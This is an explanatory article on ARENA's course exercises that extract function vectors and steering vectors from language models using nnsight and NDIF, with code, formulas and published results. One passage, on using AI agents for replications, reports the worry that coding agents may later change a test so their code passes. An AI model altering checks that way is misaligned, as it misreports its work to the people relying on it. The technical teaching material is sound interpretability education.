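# ARENA's exercises on function vectors and model steering with nnsight and NDIF

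## What the exercises are and where they sit in the ARENA course

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety. Its organisers scheduled the ninth run for 5 October to 6 November 2026. They also publish the teaching materials online for free and run a Slack group for people studying alone. One set of exercises, in the chapter on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), covers function vectors and model steering. Students write code that extracts a vector from a language model while it is naming opposites, then inserts that vector while the model processes a prompt that gives no hint of opposites. If the code works, the inserted vector makes the model name an opposite.

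Most of the exercises follow *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Todd, Li and colleagues extracted function vectors for many tasks. The last part follows Alex Turner and colleagues, who steered the older model GPT-2 XL by adding a vector to its internal states. Students also learn to use nnsight, a Python library for reading and changing values inside a model while it runs, and NDIF, a shared service that runs nnsight experiments on models it hosts.

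### The concepts, on one antonym prompt

Take this prompt:

`hot: cold, old:`

A language model predicts what text comes next, and here a sensible continuation is "young". ("New" would also fit, which complicates scoring.) The prompt doesn't state the task, so the model has to work out from the first pair that the word after a colon is the opposite of the word before it. This is called in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers that training has fixed. OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated the ability in 2020, according to Bau Lab's *Week 0*, the first lecture of a course from the Northeastern University group behind the function-vector paper.

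One pair is thin evidence. "Hot: cold" also fits the task "give a word that often goes with this one", so researchers usually put several pairs in the prompt. At the other extreme is the zero-shot prompt, which contains the query but no worked examples:

`old:`

Here the model has no particular reason to write "young".

To see where the task could be stored, one needs a rough picture of a transformer, the type of network behind almost all language models. It first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A Bau Lab tutorial presents the rest as a grid of states, with a column for each token that rises through the layers. At each point of the grid sits a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This is the token's hidden state. A layer does not overwrite it; the layer computes something and adds the result. The running total is the residual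 stream, and for one token at layer ℓ it obeys

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h is the hidden state, a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and m is the output of its feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. After the last layer the model turns the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

The final token in the antonym prompt is the second colon, so the information the model uses to choose "young" must reach that colon's hidden state by the top of the network. A colon by itself carries no information about age or opposites. Attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one, bring it in. Some heads might carry over the word "old", and others something about the relation between "hot" and "cold".

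Ben Adeola (2024), an independent researcher who gave a talk on this experiment at the Python conference Conf42, offered a simplified picture of what the colon's hidden state might contain. Part of it records that the token is a colon, part records that the task is to give the opposite, and part records the coming answer. If the hidden state is averaged over many antonym prompts, the answer should average out because it changes from prompt to prompt, while the task should remain because it is always the same. Because layers combine their outputs by addition, an experimenter can then add the average to the hidden state in another run and hope that the later layers treat it as they would task information from a real antonym prompt. This assumes that the model stores the task in a form that averaging and adding leave intact, which the architecture doesn't guarantee, so students have to test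 it.

The test that finds the responsible components is activation patching: replacing an internal value in one run of a model with a value from other runs, to see what changes. It works best when the prompts differ in exactly one respect. *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 Lines*, a beginner's tutorial, uses two sentences that are identical except that the character's last name is Hart in one and Carroll in the other, so that any difference between the two residual streams must come from the name. For antonyms the difference has to lie in the task. Add a second pair to the prompt and swap the answers:

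`hot: cold, wet: dry, old:`

`hot: dry, wet: cold, old:`

The second line is a shuffled-label prompt, which has the same words and length but whose examples no longer show the task. An experimenter can record one attention head's average output at the final colon over many intact prompts, then substitute that average for the head's output during a run on the shuffled prompt. If "young" becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task. If it doesn't, that head alone is not enough to convey the task.

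### The four parts

The following second-hand outline comes from the week 11 page, *Steering & function vectors*, of arena-in-12-weeks, an anonymous study guide to ARENA's materials.

1. Introduction to nnsight. Students learn to read and edit hidden states in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.
2. Task-encoding hidden states. Students compute a layer-average vector, which is the mean hidden state at the last token of many prompts that demonstrate one task, and insert it into runs on zero-shot prompts.
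3. Function vectors. Students use activation patching to find the attention heads that matter most for in-context learning. They then sum those heads' mean outputs on prompts for one task, and the sum is the function vector.
4. Steering vectors in GPT-2 XL. Students add a vector that shifts what the model writes about, or in what mood. In the best-known demonstration the model drifts into talking about weddings in the middle of a sentence.

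In both Part 2 and Part 3, a vector taken from antonym prompts makes the model produce antonyms on other prompts. Part 2 uses a whole hidden state, which contains everything the model has gathered at that token, so success shows only that the task is encoded somewhere in that state. Part 3 uses a function vector, built from a few attention heads that the student selects by their measured effect, so success narrows down where the model encodes the task. According to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the vector triggers a procedure that the rest of the model executes, rather than carrying out the task itself.

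The anonymous guide treats the first three parts as core work and the fourth as an extra. Its rule that pairs of students write down the layer, token position and vector scale before running a steering experiment is worth keeping. Students can choose all three freely, and one who tries enough combinations will eventually get a striking output.

### How Callum McDougall built the set

Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, wrote the original exercises, starting from an NDIF demonstration notebook that showed basic nnsight syntax. There was no comparable notebook for the function-vector results, so McDougall worked through the paper section by section and learned nnsight along the way. For instance, when the paper required generating several tokens in a row, McDougall worked out how to do that in nnsight. Most of this replication took one intense weekend.

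Some of the function-vector paper's authors were collaborating on the project and answered McDougall's questions about points the text left unclear. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman answered others on nnsight's Discord channel. Five of the paper's six authors also co-wrote *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), so students are in effect learning the method with tools from the laboratory that invented it. That makes the exercises run smoothly, but it also makes a successful replication here less independent than one by an unconnected group using its own code.

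Ben Adeola's slides from 2024 credit ARENA for the code that averages the hidden states and inserts the result, so the exercises existed by then. Chloe Li later updated and extended the material.

The replication shaped the design of the early exercises. McDougall had planned them in two steps. Students would run the model on antonym prompts to extract the vector h, then run it again on a different prompt and insert h. Partway through, McDougall realised that nnsight can do both in a single forward pass (one trip of the data through the network). The antonym prompts and the zero-shot prompts go in together, and the code takes the average from the first group and applies it to the second while the model is still running. McDougall found this confusing enough to draw a diagram of the two arrangements. The finished exercises keep the separate steps, then ask students to merge them, and include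 a polished version of the diagram. Students therefore have working code for each half before they attempt the combined version, where the order of operations is hard to see.

Across the whole set, McDougall tends to turn places where the author got stuck into hints. Each section should end with a plot or some text from the model, since passing an automatic check is a dull reward. McDougall also wants topics that belong to live research, teach theory and coding together, and need little computing power. Function vectors were McDougall's model case for combining theory and coding, because students learn nnsight and the research idea at the same time.

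### Number, prerequisites and the 2026 course

The set is number 1.3.2 in the current materials. The direct evidence is second-hand, from the same anonymous guide, which gives the full title as "1.3.2 Function Vectors & Model Steering". ARENA's own numbering is consistent with this because it leaves a gap at 1.3.2. In February 2026, ARENA named section 1.3 "Probing & Representations" and gave 1.3.1 to linear probes (simple classifiers trained on hidden states), 1.3.3 to sparse autoencoders (networks that split hidden states into more interpretable pieces) and 1.3.4 to activation oracles. The guide's neighbouring numbers also match ARENA's, in arena-in-12-weeks' *Linear probes* and *SAEs on real models*.

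McDougall's *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the number 1.3.2 for the sparse-autoencoder exercises, and section 1.3 had a different subject then. A recommendation of "1.3.2" in a forum post from that period therefore does not refer to the function-vector exercises.

The renumbering was part of what ARENA called the biggest expansion of its materials so far. McDougall added a chapter on alignment science, with five exercise sets that take one to two days each, and new interpretability sets on linear probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs. ARENA also moved all the materials to a new website. The programme itself has also changed since its second run, which ARENA opened in May 2023. That run lasted six weeks and was meant to prepare people for careers as research engineers.

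Participants in London cover interpretability in one week, between an optional week on neural networks and a week on reinforcement learning. After the core exercises they choose from many exercise sets, so someone who attended ARENA may not have done this one. In the eighth run, in May and June 2026, nine of the 26 participants named interpretability as their favourite part of the curriculum. But several told ARENA that the pace was too intense, and some said they had finished only about half of the intended material.

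ARENA recommends section 1.1, in which students build a transformer from scratch, as a prerequisite for the exercise sets it added in 2026. It describes section 1.2, an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, as useful groundwork for some of those sets. The same preparation suits the function-vector exercises, especially part 3, which will be hard for someone who has never seen how the outputs of separate attention heads are added together.

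Two of the newer sets apply the same techniques to questions closer to AI safety. In 4.1, on emergent misalignment (narrow training that makes a model behave badly in general), students run steering experiments and study how they go wrong. In 4.4, they steer a model along a direction that separates its usual assistant persona from more fanciful ones, and build a pipeline that extracts vectors for particular character traits. ARENA lists no strict dependency between these and the function-vector set, but a student who has already computed an average, inserted it and watched the output change will find the central step familiar.

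An AI agent can produce a replication from the paper alone, so it is fair to ask whether anyone should still write such code by hand. Earlier versions of ARENA advised students to work without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In 2026 McDougall instead suggested that more people use language models to move quickly and complete only the exercises that seem worth the effort. McDougall argued that the materials still provide things that a coding agent with a paper would not: tested code, an order of steps designed for learning, an account of how each topic relates to the rest of the field, and exercises that expose the ways a method can fail. On the last point, McDougall worried that agents write a decent first version and a test for it, but may later change the test so that the code passes. Set 4.1 addresses this with a steering experiment that fails, and students have to explain why.

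The argument about tested code is harder to apply to the function-vector exercises. McDougall made it for notebooks that were new in 2026 and were meant, among other things, to spare students from code written for models that a remote service no longer supports. The function-vector exercises are older and rely on a changing library and a remote service, so their code stays reliable only as long as someone maintains it.

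## Reading and changing a model's internals with nnsight and NDIF

The exercises require reading and changing a model's hidden states as it runs. PyTorch, the Python library in which most open language models run, allows both through hooks, which are functions that a programmer attaches to one part of the model and removes afterwards. Each access point needs its own function, written separately from the line that runs the model, so larger experiments get hard to follow. With nnsight, the user writes all the steps in one block, in the order they happen. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare the two on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, by switching on three neurons to change the model's answer from "truth" to "lie". This takes six lines of code with hooks and three with nnsight.

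### One intervention, step by step

The code below is an illustration, not ARENA's own. It uses the syntax of version 0.8.4 (November 2026), as given on the package page of NDIF's *nnsight*. The model is the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state and runs on a laptop. The first half reads the hidden state at the end of an antonym prompt:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

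model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace("hot: cold, wet: dry, old:"):
    state = model.transformer.h[6].output[:, -1].save()

print(state.shape)    # torch.Size([1, 768])
```

`dispatch=True` loads the model's weights straight away. Without it, nnsight builds only an outline that records the shape of each weight. `model.trace` opens the trace, the block in which a user states what to read or change. `h[6]` is the seventh layer, because Python counts from zero. Its output has three dimensions (prompt, token, and the 768 numbers), and `[:, -1]` picks the last token of every prompt.

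The second half puts that state into a run on a zero-shot prompt:

```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke("old:"):
        before = model.lm_head.output[:, -1].save()

    with tracer.invoke("old:"):
        model.transformer.h[6].output[:, -1] = state
        after = model.lm_head.output[:, -1].save()
```

`lm_head` is the model's last step, which scores every possible next token. The two prompts go through the model in one batch, but the code in each invoke block applies only to its own prompt. The first block is therefore a control, and a student can compare the score of "young" in `before` and `after`. Writing `+=` instead of `=` would add the state to the existing one rather than replace it. This is a weak test because it uses a single antonym prompt and a very small model, which is one reason the exercises average over many prompts and use GPT-J.

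The first half also runs the model's last five layers unnecessarily. Calling `tracer.stop()` ends the run early. According to NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, this often makes such runs two to five times faster on large models.

Steering GPT-2 XL requires generating several tokens, so the exercises use `model.generate` instead of `model.trace` and loop over `tracer.iter` to access each generation step. The loop should have an explicit end, as in `tracer.iter[:5]`, because in nnsight 0.6.2 an open-ended loop waited forever for further steps and the code after it in the block never ran.

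### What happens inside a trace

A trace looks like ordinary Python but runs differently. When the program reaches the `with` line, nnsight captures the code in the block and starts it in a separate thread, a second sequence of instructions within the same program. The model then begins its forward pass. When the user's code needs the output of layer 6, the thread pauses until the model has computed it. A hook then passes the real tensor (PyTorch's word for an array of numbers) to the user's code, which reads or changes it, and the model continues with the result. The fullest description of this process is on an earlier package page, for version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight*, and the shorter text for 0.8.4 is consistent with it.

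This is why unsaved values are unavailable afterwards. Python frees the memory the block used, except for values the user marked with `.save()`. Without that call, `state` would be gone before the second trace could use it. The restriction is annoying in small experiments, but a large model produces a hidden state for every token at every layer, and keeping them all would soon fill the memory.

It also explains why the user has to access modules in the order they run. If a block accesses layer 8 and then layer 6, nnsight raises an `OutOfOrderError`, because the model has already passed layer 6 and does not go back. The rule applies to each invoke block separately, so in the example above, the second block can access layer 6 even though the first has already accessed the final scores.

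In the original design, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described in 2024 and 2025, each operation in a trace added a node to an intervention graph, a record of what to do once the model ran. The code in the trace did not handle real data. An early forum post by the developers, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, describes `.save()` as turning the placeholder tensors inside the block into tensors with data outside it.

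The paper defines the graph formally. A model is a computation graph C = (V, A, E), where V is a set of values, A a set of operations and E the arrows between them. The user's edit is a second, smaller graph C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows connect them:

- getters, G ⊆ V × A′, which carry a value from the model into the user's operations;
- setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, which carry a value from the user's operations back into the model.

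The combined graph must not contain a loop. A user cannot use the output of layer 8 to change layer 6 in the same run, because the output of layer 8 depends on layer 6. This limit applies in every version, but the thread design added a stricter rule about the order of the code. The earlier graph system sorted operations by the module they depended on, so two unrelated reads could be written in either order.

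### Running the same code on NDIF

A program could save the graph as a JSON text file and send it to another computer, so the model no longer had to run on the researcher's own machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted this because interpretability researchers were mostly studying weak models. They surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much better open models existed.

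To run a trace remotely, a user sets a key and adds one argument:

```python
import nnsight

nnsight.CONFIG.set_default_api_key("paste the key here")
llama = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with llama.trace("hot: cold, wet: dry, old:", remote=True):
    state = llama.model.layers[16].output[:, -1].save()
```

There is no `dispatch=True` here, so the user's computer never loads the weights. (The path to a layer has also changed, from `transformer.h` to `model.layers`, because each family of models names its parts differently.)

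In the paper's system, setting `remote=True` sent the prompt and the intervention graph to NDIF's front-end server. The server passed them to the machines holding the model, which ran the model and the edits together. The saved values went into a store, and the user's computer fetched them once it was notified that the job was done. According to NDIF, the current server runs the intervention code that users submit.

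NDIF returns only saved values, so doing the arithmetic inside the trace keeps the download small. Saving the probability of "young" returns one number, whereas saving `lm_head.output` returns a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For experiments with many runs, such as the search over attention heads, a `session` groups several traces into one request, and later traces can use values from earlier ones without a download. Petals, an older service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has to send hidden states to the user for editing and then take them back. In the paper's tests, the two services were about equally fast at plain text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at interventions.

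Many users can share one loaded model because each edit lasts only while its request is running and leaves the weights unchanged. In the version the paper tested, requests waited in a queue and each got its own forward pass. Sharing saves every user the loading time, which was 44 seconds for Llama 3.1 70B on the paper's hardware.

The move from graphs to code makes this sharing harder to secure. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had criticised Garçon, Anthropic's internal research system, because it let researchers run arbitrary code, so each of them needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF's server now has a sandboxed mode that runs each untrusted request in a fresh process. This mode is off by default when a university installs the server from source.

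A user of NDIF needs a free API key, a model that NDIF hosts, and permission to use that model. Permission comes through Hugging Face, the website from which nnsight downloads the model's outline. The owners of some models there, including Llama, approve users individually. NDIF may also restrict who can use its computers. Its page *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded ones to education and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, but its page *Get Started* describes all hosted models as open for public use. The organizers of a course in London would do well to settle this before the first day. The nnsight library has no such restriction and works anywhere on the user's own hardware.

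NDIF's web page *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists GPT-J, Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator among the models for remote access. It doesn't list GPT-2 XL, but NDIF can load other models on demand, so remote use may still be possible. *Steering & function vectors* tells students to run GPT-2 XL on their own GPU with `REMOTE = False`. NDIF's status page lists the models available at a given moment.

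The US National Science Foundation funds the project, Northeastern University develops it, and the computers belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. In the paper's acknowledgements, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Callum McDougall for the nnsight tutorial in the ARENA 3.0 materials.

### A local GPU or NDIF

Someone with a suitable GPU could also use a competing library. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching in four libraries, using a batch of 32 sentences on a machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. The times are in seconds.

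| Library | GPT-2 XL: loading | GPT-2 XL: patching | Llama 3.1 8B: loading | Llama 3.1 8B: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnsight | 3.5 | 0.07 | 6.0 | 0.34 |
| baukit | 3.1 | 0.07 | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 0.07 | 5.7 | 0.35 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 0.21 | 20.6 | 0.33 |

TransformerLens loads models slowly, probably because it converts them all to its own standard format. The paper calls slow loading the only exception to comparable times, but TransformerLens also took almost three times as long to patch GPT-2 XL. Otherwise, speed is little reason to prefer one library, and the paper recommends choosing by features and ease of use.

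The comparison between local and remote runs used OPT, a family of Meta models in many sizes. The times are in seconds.

| Parameters | Local: loading | Local: patching | NDIF: setup | NDIF: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 66 billion | 23.7 | 1.89 | 0.4 | 2.74 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that communication adds a roughly constant delay, and that remote execution is faster from about three billion parameters. The delay is fairly constant, at 0.3 to 0.6 seconds for models up to 30 billion parameters and 0.85 seconds at 66 billion. Remote execution on NDIF is faster only if loading time is included, and in that case it was already faster at 1.3 billion parameters. Patching alone was slower remotely than locally at every size.

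Students load a model once and then run it many times, which favours the local GPU. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters, close to GPT-J's size, NDIF is about 3.2 seconds faster at the start but 0.3 seconds slower on each run, so the local GPU catches up after about eleven runs. Queues make NDIF slower still. In a test with up to 100 simultaneous users, the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, so a class of 26 submitting runs at the same time would notice the delay.

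But few students have an H100, and for most of them the choice between running a model locally and on NDIF will depend on memory. GPT-J needs about 12 gigabytes in a 16-bit number format, which is too much for most laptops. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and needs about 3 gigabytes in the same format. Unless they have a large GPU, students are better off running GPT-J on NDIF. They can run GPT-2 XL locally.

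### A silent error: `output[0]`

Old nnsight code can run under the new version without an error and still do the wrong thing. In the documentation for 0.6.2, a GPT-2 layer returns a tuple (a Python list of fixed length) with the hidden states as its first item, so code from that time uses `output[0]` to get them. In 0.8.4 the same layer returns the tensor directly, and `output[0]` selects the hidden states of the first prompt in the batch.

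Suppose a batch contains two prompts of ten tokens each. The shapes are then:

| Expression | When the layer returns a tuple | When it returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output` | tuple | [2, 10, 768] |
| `output[0]` | [2, 10, 768] | [10, 768] |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | [2, 768] | [10] |
| `output[0][:, -1].mean(dim=0)` | [768] | [] (one number) |

In the old case, `output[0][:, -1]` is the hidden state of the last token in each prompt. In the new case, it is the last of the 768 numbers at each of the ten tokens in the first prompt, and the second prompt is left out. The final row shows how a student would compute a layer-average vector. The vector should have 768 entries, but the result is a single number.

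Inserting it doesn't raise an error either. If the student calls the result `h` and writes `output[0][:, -1] += h` in the next trace, PyTorch adds that one number to the last entry of every token's hidden state in the first prompt and leaves the other 767 entries unchanged. The model's answers will probably stay the same, and the student may conclude that this layer does not encode the task.

The mistake shows up in `print(h.shape)`, which gives `torch.Size([])` instead of `torch.Size([768])`. `scan` reports shapes without running the full model, which helps when each run is slow. Writing out all three dimensions, as in `output[0][:, -1, :]`, is also safer, because PyTorch raises an error if the tensor has only two. The correct form for GPT-2 in 0.8.4 is `output[:, -1, :]`.

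Testing on a single prompt may not reveal the problem. The sample code in *Steering & function vectors* adds a steering vector with `output[0][:] +=`, which steers only the first prompt in a batch under the new version. If the batch has only one prompt, the result is therefore correct under both versions.

The change probably started in Transformers, the Hugging Face library that supplies the models, rather than in nnsight. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that Llama and Qwen layers began returning tensors instead of tuples with Transformers 4.54, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Attention modules still return tuples, so deleting every `[0]` from old code would break the parts that read attention outputs. Dumas's library, a thin layer on top of nnsight, provides `layers_output[i]`, which is a tensor for every model, and checks the shapes when a model loads. These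 checks detected the 4.54 change on the day it came out. In 2025 Dumas still listed remote execution on NDIF as future work, so students who run GPT-J there should check the shapes themselves.

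## Extracting a function vector and testing it

Once students can read and change hidden states, they can test whether GPT-J's hidden state at the end of a prompt encodes the antonym task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* opens with a quick experiment on this question, which Part 2 of the exercises follows.

### The layer-average vector

For a set P of antonym prompts, the layer-average vector at layer ℓ is the mean of the last token's hidden states h(ℓ, p):

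h̄(ℓ) = (1/|P|) Σ h(ℓ, p), summed over the prompts p in P

When the researchers added this vector to the last token of zero-shot prompts, at layer 12 of GPT-J's 28 layers, the model gave the right antonym for 24.3% of new words.

So the average encodes the antonym task in a form that later layers can use. But antonyms were a favourable case. Across six tasks, layer averages raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%.

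Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson independently found a similar effect in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). The two groups posted their papers on the same day, according to the project page of *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Hendel's group took the hidden state from one prompt with five examples, without averaging, and used this task vector to replace the state in the new run, according to *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025).

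### Finding the heads

To find which components supply the task, Todd and colleagues searched only the attention heads, since these bring in information from earlier tokens. A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs, a(ℓ) = Σ a(ℓ, j), so an experimenter can change one head's term and leave the rest alone. (PyTorch's attention module returns only the finished sum. The code therefore has to reach the heads' outputs before the matrix that combines them.)

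The search for GPT-J went as follows.

1. For each task t, run the model on 100 intact prompts with ten examples each, and average every head's output at the last token. Call the mean ā(ℓ, j, t).
2. Run the model on 25 shuffled-label prompts for the task and record the probability of the right answer.
3. Run each shuffled prompt again, once per head, with that head's output replaced by its mean. The rise in the right answer's probability is the head's indirect effect on that prompt.
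4. Average the indirect effects over the prompts of each task, then over the tasks. The result is the head's average indirect effect.
5. Take the ten heads with the highest average indirect effect, and add up their means for one task.

In symbols, let f(p)[y] be the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt p, and let p̃ be a shuffled-label prompt from the set P̃(t). For head j in layer ℓ, the indirect effect (IE) and its average (AIE) over the set of tasks T are:

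IE(ℓ, j, p̃) = f(p̃ with a(ℓ, j) := ā(ℓ, j, t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

AIE(ℓ, j) = (1/|T|) Σ over t of (1/|P̃(t)|) Σ over p̃ of IE(ℓ, j, p̃)

If A is the set of ten chosen heads, the function vector for task t is:

v(t) = Σ ā(ℓ, j, t), summed over the heads (ℓ, j) in A

All tasks use the same heads, and only the means differ.

In an invented example, the model gives "young" a probability of 0.04 after a shuffled prompt ending in "old:". Replacing one head's output with its antonym mean raises this to 0.10, so the head's indirect effect on this prompt is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. If the same head scores 0.02 and −0.01 on two other prompts, its average over the three is about 0.023. In the real experiment, GPT-J's strongest head had an average indirect effect of about 0.053. A single head has little effect, so the vector needs several.

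GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, for a total of 448. With 25 prompts, one task takes 448 × 25 = 11,200 patched runs, plus 25 unpatched ones. The 18 tasks in the paper's search take 201,600 patched runs. Batching all 25 prompts together reduces the patched runs to 448 passes per task. At the patching speed that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured for a model of similar size, one task might take a few minutes on an H100. Students can save more time by scoring the heads on antonyms alone. The risk is modest because the influential heads in GPT-J were fairly consistent across tasks.

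Newer methods avoid most of these runs. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler et al., 2026) uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which runs the model once and works backwards from the answer to estimate every head's contribution. On Llama 3.1 8B, this processed 1,308 prompts a minute, compared with 1.63 for patching. The resulting vectors were also up to 19 percentage points more accurate when one set of heads was used for every task. With separate heads for each task, the two methods were about equally accurate. These experiments used written instructions, so the gains may not carry over to ARENA's prompts, which use examples.

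*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes another way to choose heads, based on how far each head's output differs from a statistical prediction. Seven to ten of the ten chosen heads stayed the same when the selection was repeated on different prompts.

Adding up outputs from different layers and inserting the total at one layer is justified because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so nearby layers use roughly the same coordinates. Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's mean at its own layer in GPT-J, which worked about as well. Pham and colleagues found that inserting each mean at its own head worked better in all three of their models, by up to 16 points.

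### Whether the model needs these heads

Patching shows that a head can help the model recover a task, but not that the model depends on that head when the examples are intact. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested for this dependence in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by disabling heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced each chosen head's output with its average over many tasks, which removes information about the current task.

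The main rival explanation of in-context learning was induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Three of GPT-J's ten function-vector heads also do this, so Yin and Steinhardt disabled each kind of head while sparing the strongest heads of the other kind. In models above one billion parameters, disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy sharply, while disabling induction heads reduced it about as little as disabling random heads. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so no head was tested on the tasks used to select it.

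This is good support for the head search, at least in models of GPT-J's size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. They are also related, because many function-vector heads in the Pythia models, whose training history is public, were induction heads earlier in training.

### Accuracy in GPT-J and other models

Todd and colleagues reported their main results on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. They added the function vector at the last token, about a third of the way up the network, at layer 9 in GPT-J. They counted the model as correct if its top prediction was the first token of the right answer.

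| Model | Shuffled-label, no vector | Shuffled-label, with vector | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The zero-shot test is harder than the shuffled one because a shuffled English-French prompt still contains ten French words, which indicate what sort of answer is expected. Even the layer average, which was very weak on zero-shot prompts, reached 79.5% on shuffled prompts in GPT-J.

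These tests include only queries that the model already answers correctly when given ten examples. The 57.5% is therefore the share of those correct answers that the vector recovers, not GPT-J's accuracy on all words. Without this filter, GPT-J's results were slightly lower on a few tasks and otherwise much the same.

GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% on 34 further tasks. The vector had little effect on the tasks involving synonyms, sentiment, athletes' sports and lower-case first letters.

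How far this extends to other models is much less certain. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors, task vectors and a third steering method on up to 36 models from 14 families. Several families showed no improvement or got worse, even after tuning. For the two kinds of vector, they measured how often a model with a vector and no examples reached at least 90% of its accuracy with five examples, over 11 tasks:

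| Method | Share of model-task pairs that reached 90% |
|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 35% |

The 52% figure is generous because it uses the best result for each pair from a search over layers, numbers of heads and vector strengths. The search also suggests that a few heads do not always carry the task. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the capital-city vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Translation out of English also tended to need more heads than other tasks. Todd's group chose ten heads for GPT-J, so students who succeed with ten in that model may not succeed with ten in others.

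### Vectors in ordinary text and from other kinds of prompt

The function vector comes from prompts in a rigid format, so Todd and colleagues also tested it in ordinary sentences. They added the antonym vector at the end of a prompt and at each new token, then checked whether the antonym appeared within five tokens. For the prompt `The word "x", means`, the vector raised the rate from 1.5% to 55.2%. With the vector, GPT-J wrote that "limitless" means "finite". When the sentence asked for a synonym, the model still gave an antonym 52.7% of the time. With the English-French vector, the model sometimes translated the word and then kept writing in French.

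The vector also worked with 20 other question-and-answer layouts, though less consistently. Zero-shot accuracy averaged 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points.

In all these tests the vector came from one format and went into others. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) instead extracted vectors from different kinds of prompt and compared them. In the best models, function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the heads identified using instructions were mostly different from those identified using examples. Of the top 20 heads for each method, only seven were the same in Llama 3.2 3B, and only four in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. In some models, however,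 adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector.

Prompt format can matter even when both prompts use examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and the two vectors were nearly orthogonal. The researchers then searched for heads whose outputs stayed similar across formats. The top 20 of these heads barely overlapped with the top 20 function-vector heads.

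This is consistent with the sentence tests, since two quite different vectors can both make a model produce antonyms. But it is evidence against calling a function vector the model's general concept of "opposite". It is safer to describe the vector as a signal that the model forms from one kind of prompt and can use in many others.

### What the vector contains

To test whether the function vector just makes certain words more likely, Todd and colleagues passed it directly through the model's last step. The capital-city vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The antonym vector gave words about reversal, such as "negate" and "destroy", and the English-French vector gave nonsense.

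They then built new vectors that favoured the same words by the same amounts as the originals. A copy that matched the antonym vector's top 100 tokens had a zero-shot accuracy of 4.8%, against 48.2% for the original. Matching all 50,000 or so tokens raised it to 39.6%. This is harder to interpret, because so many probabilities largely determine the vector itself. Still, the full match for capital cities reached only 29.0%, against 83.2% for the original.

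Antonyms also rule out a fixed shift between word vectors. If adding v to the vector for "old" gave "young", and adding v to "young" gave "old", then 2v = 0, so v = 0 and the two words would have the same vector. Yet one function vector works in both directions. Its effect also drops sharply about two-thirds of the way up the network, whereas a direct push towards an answer should still work near the top. Both facts suggest that the middle layers use the vector to carry out the task.

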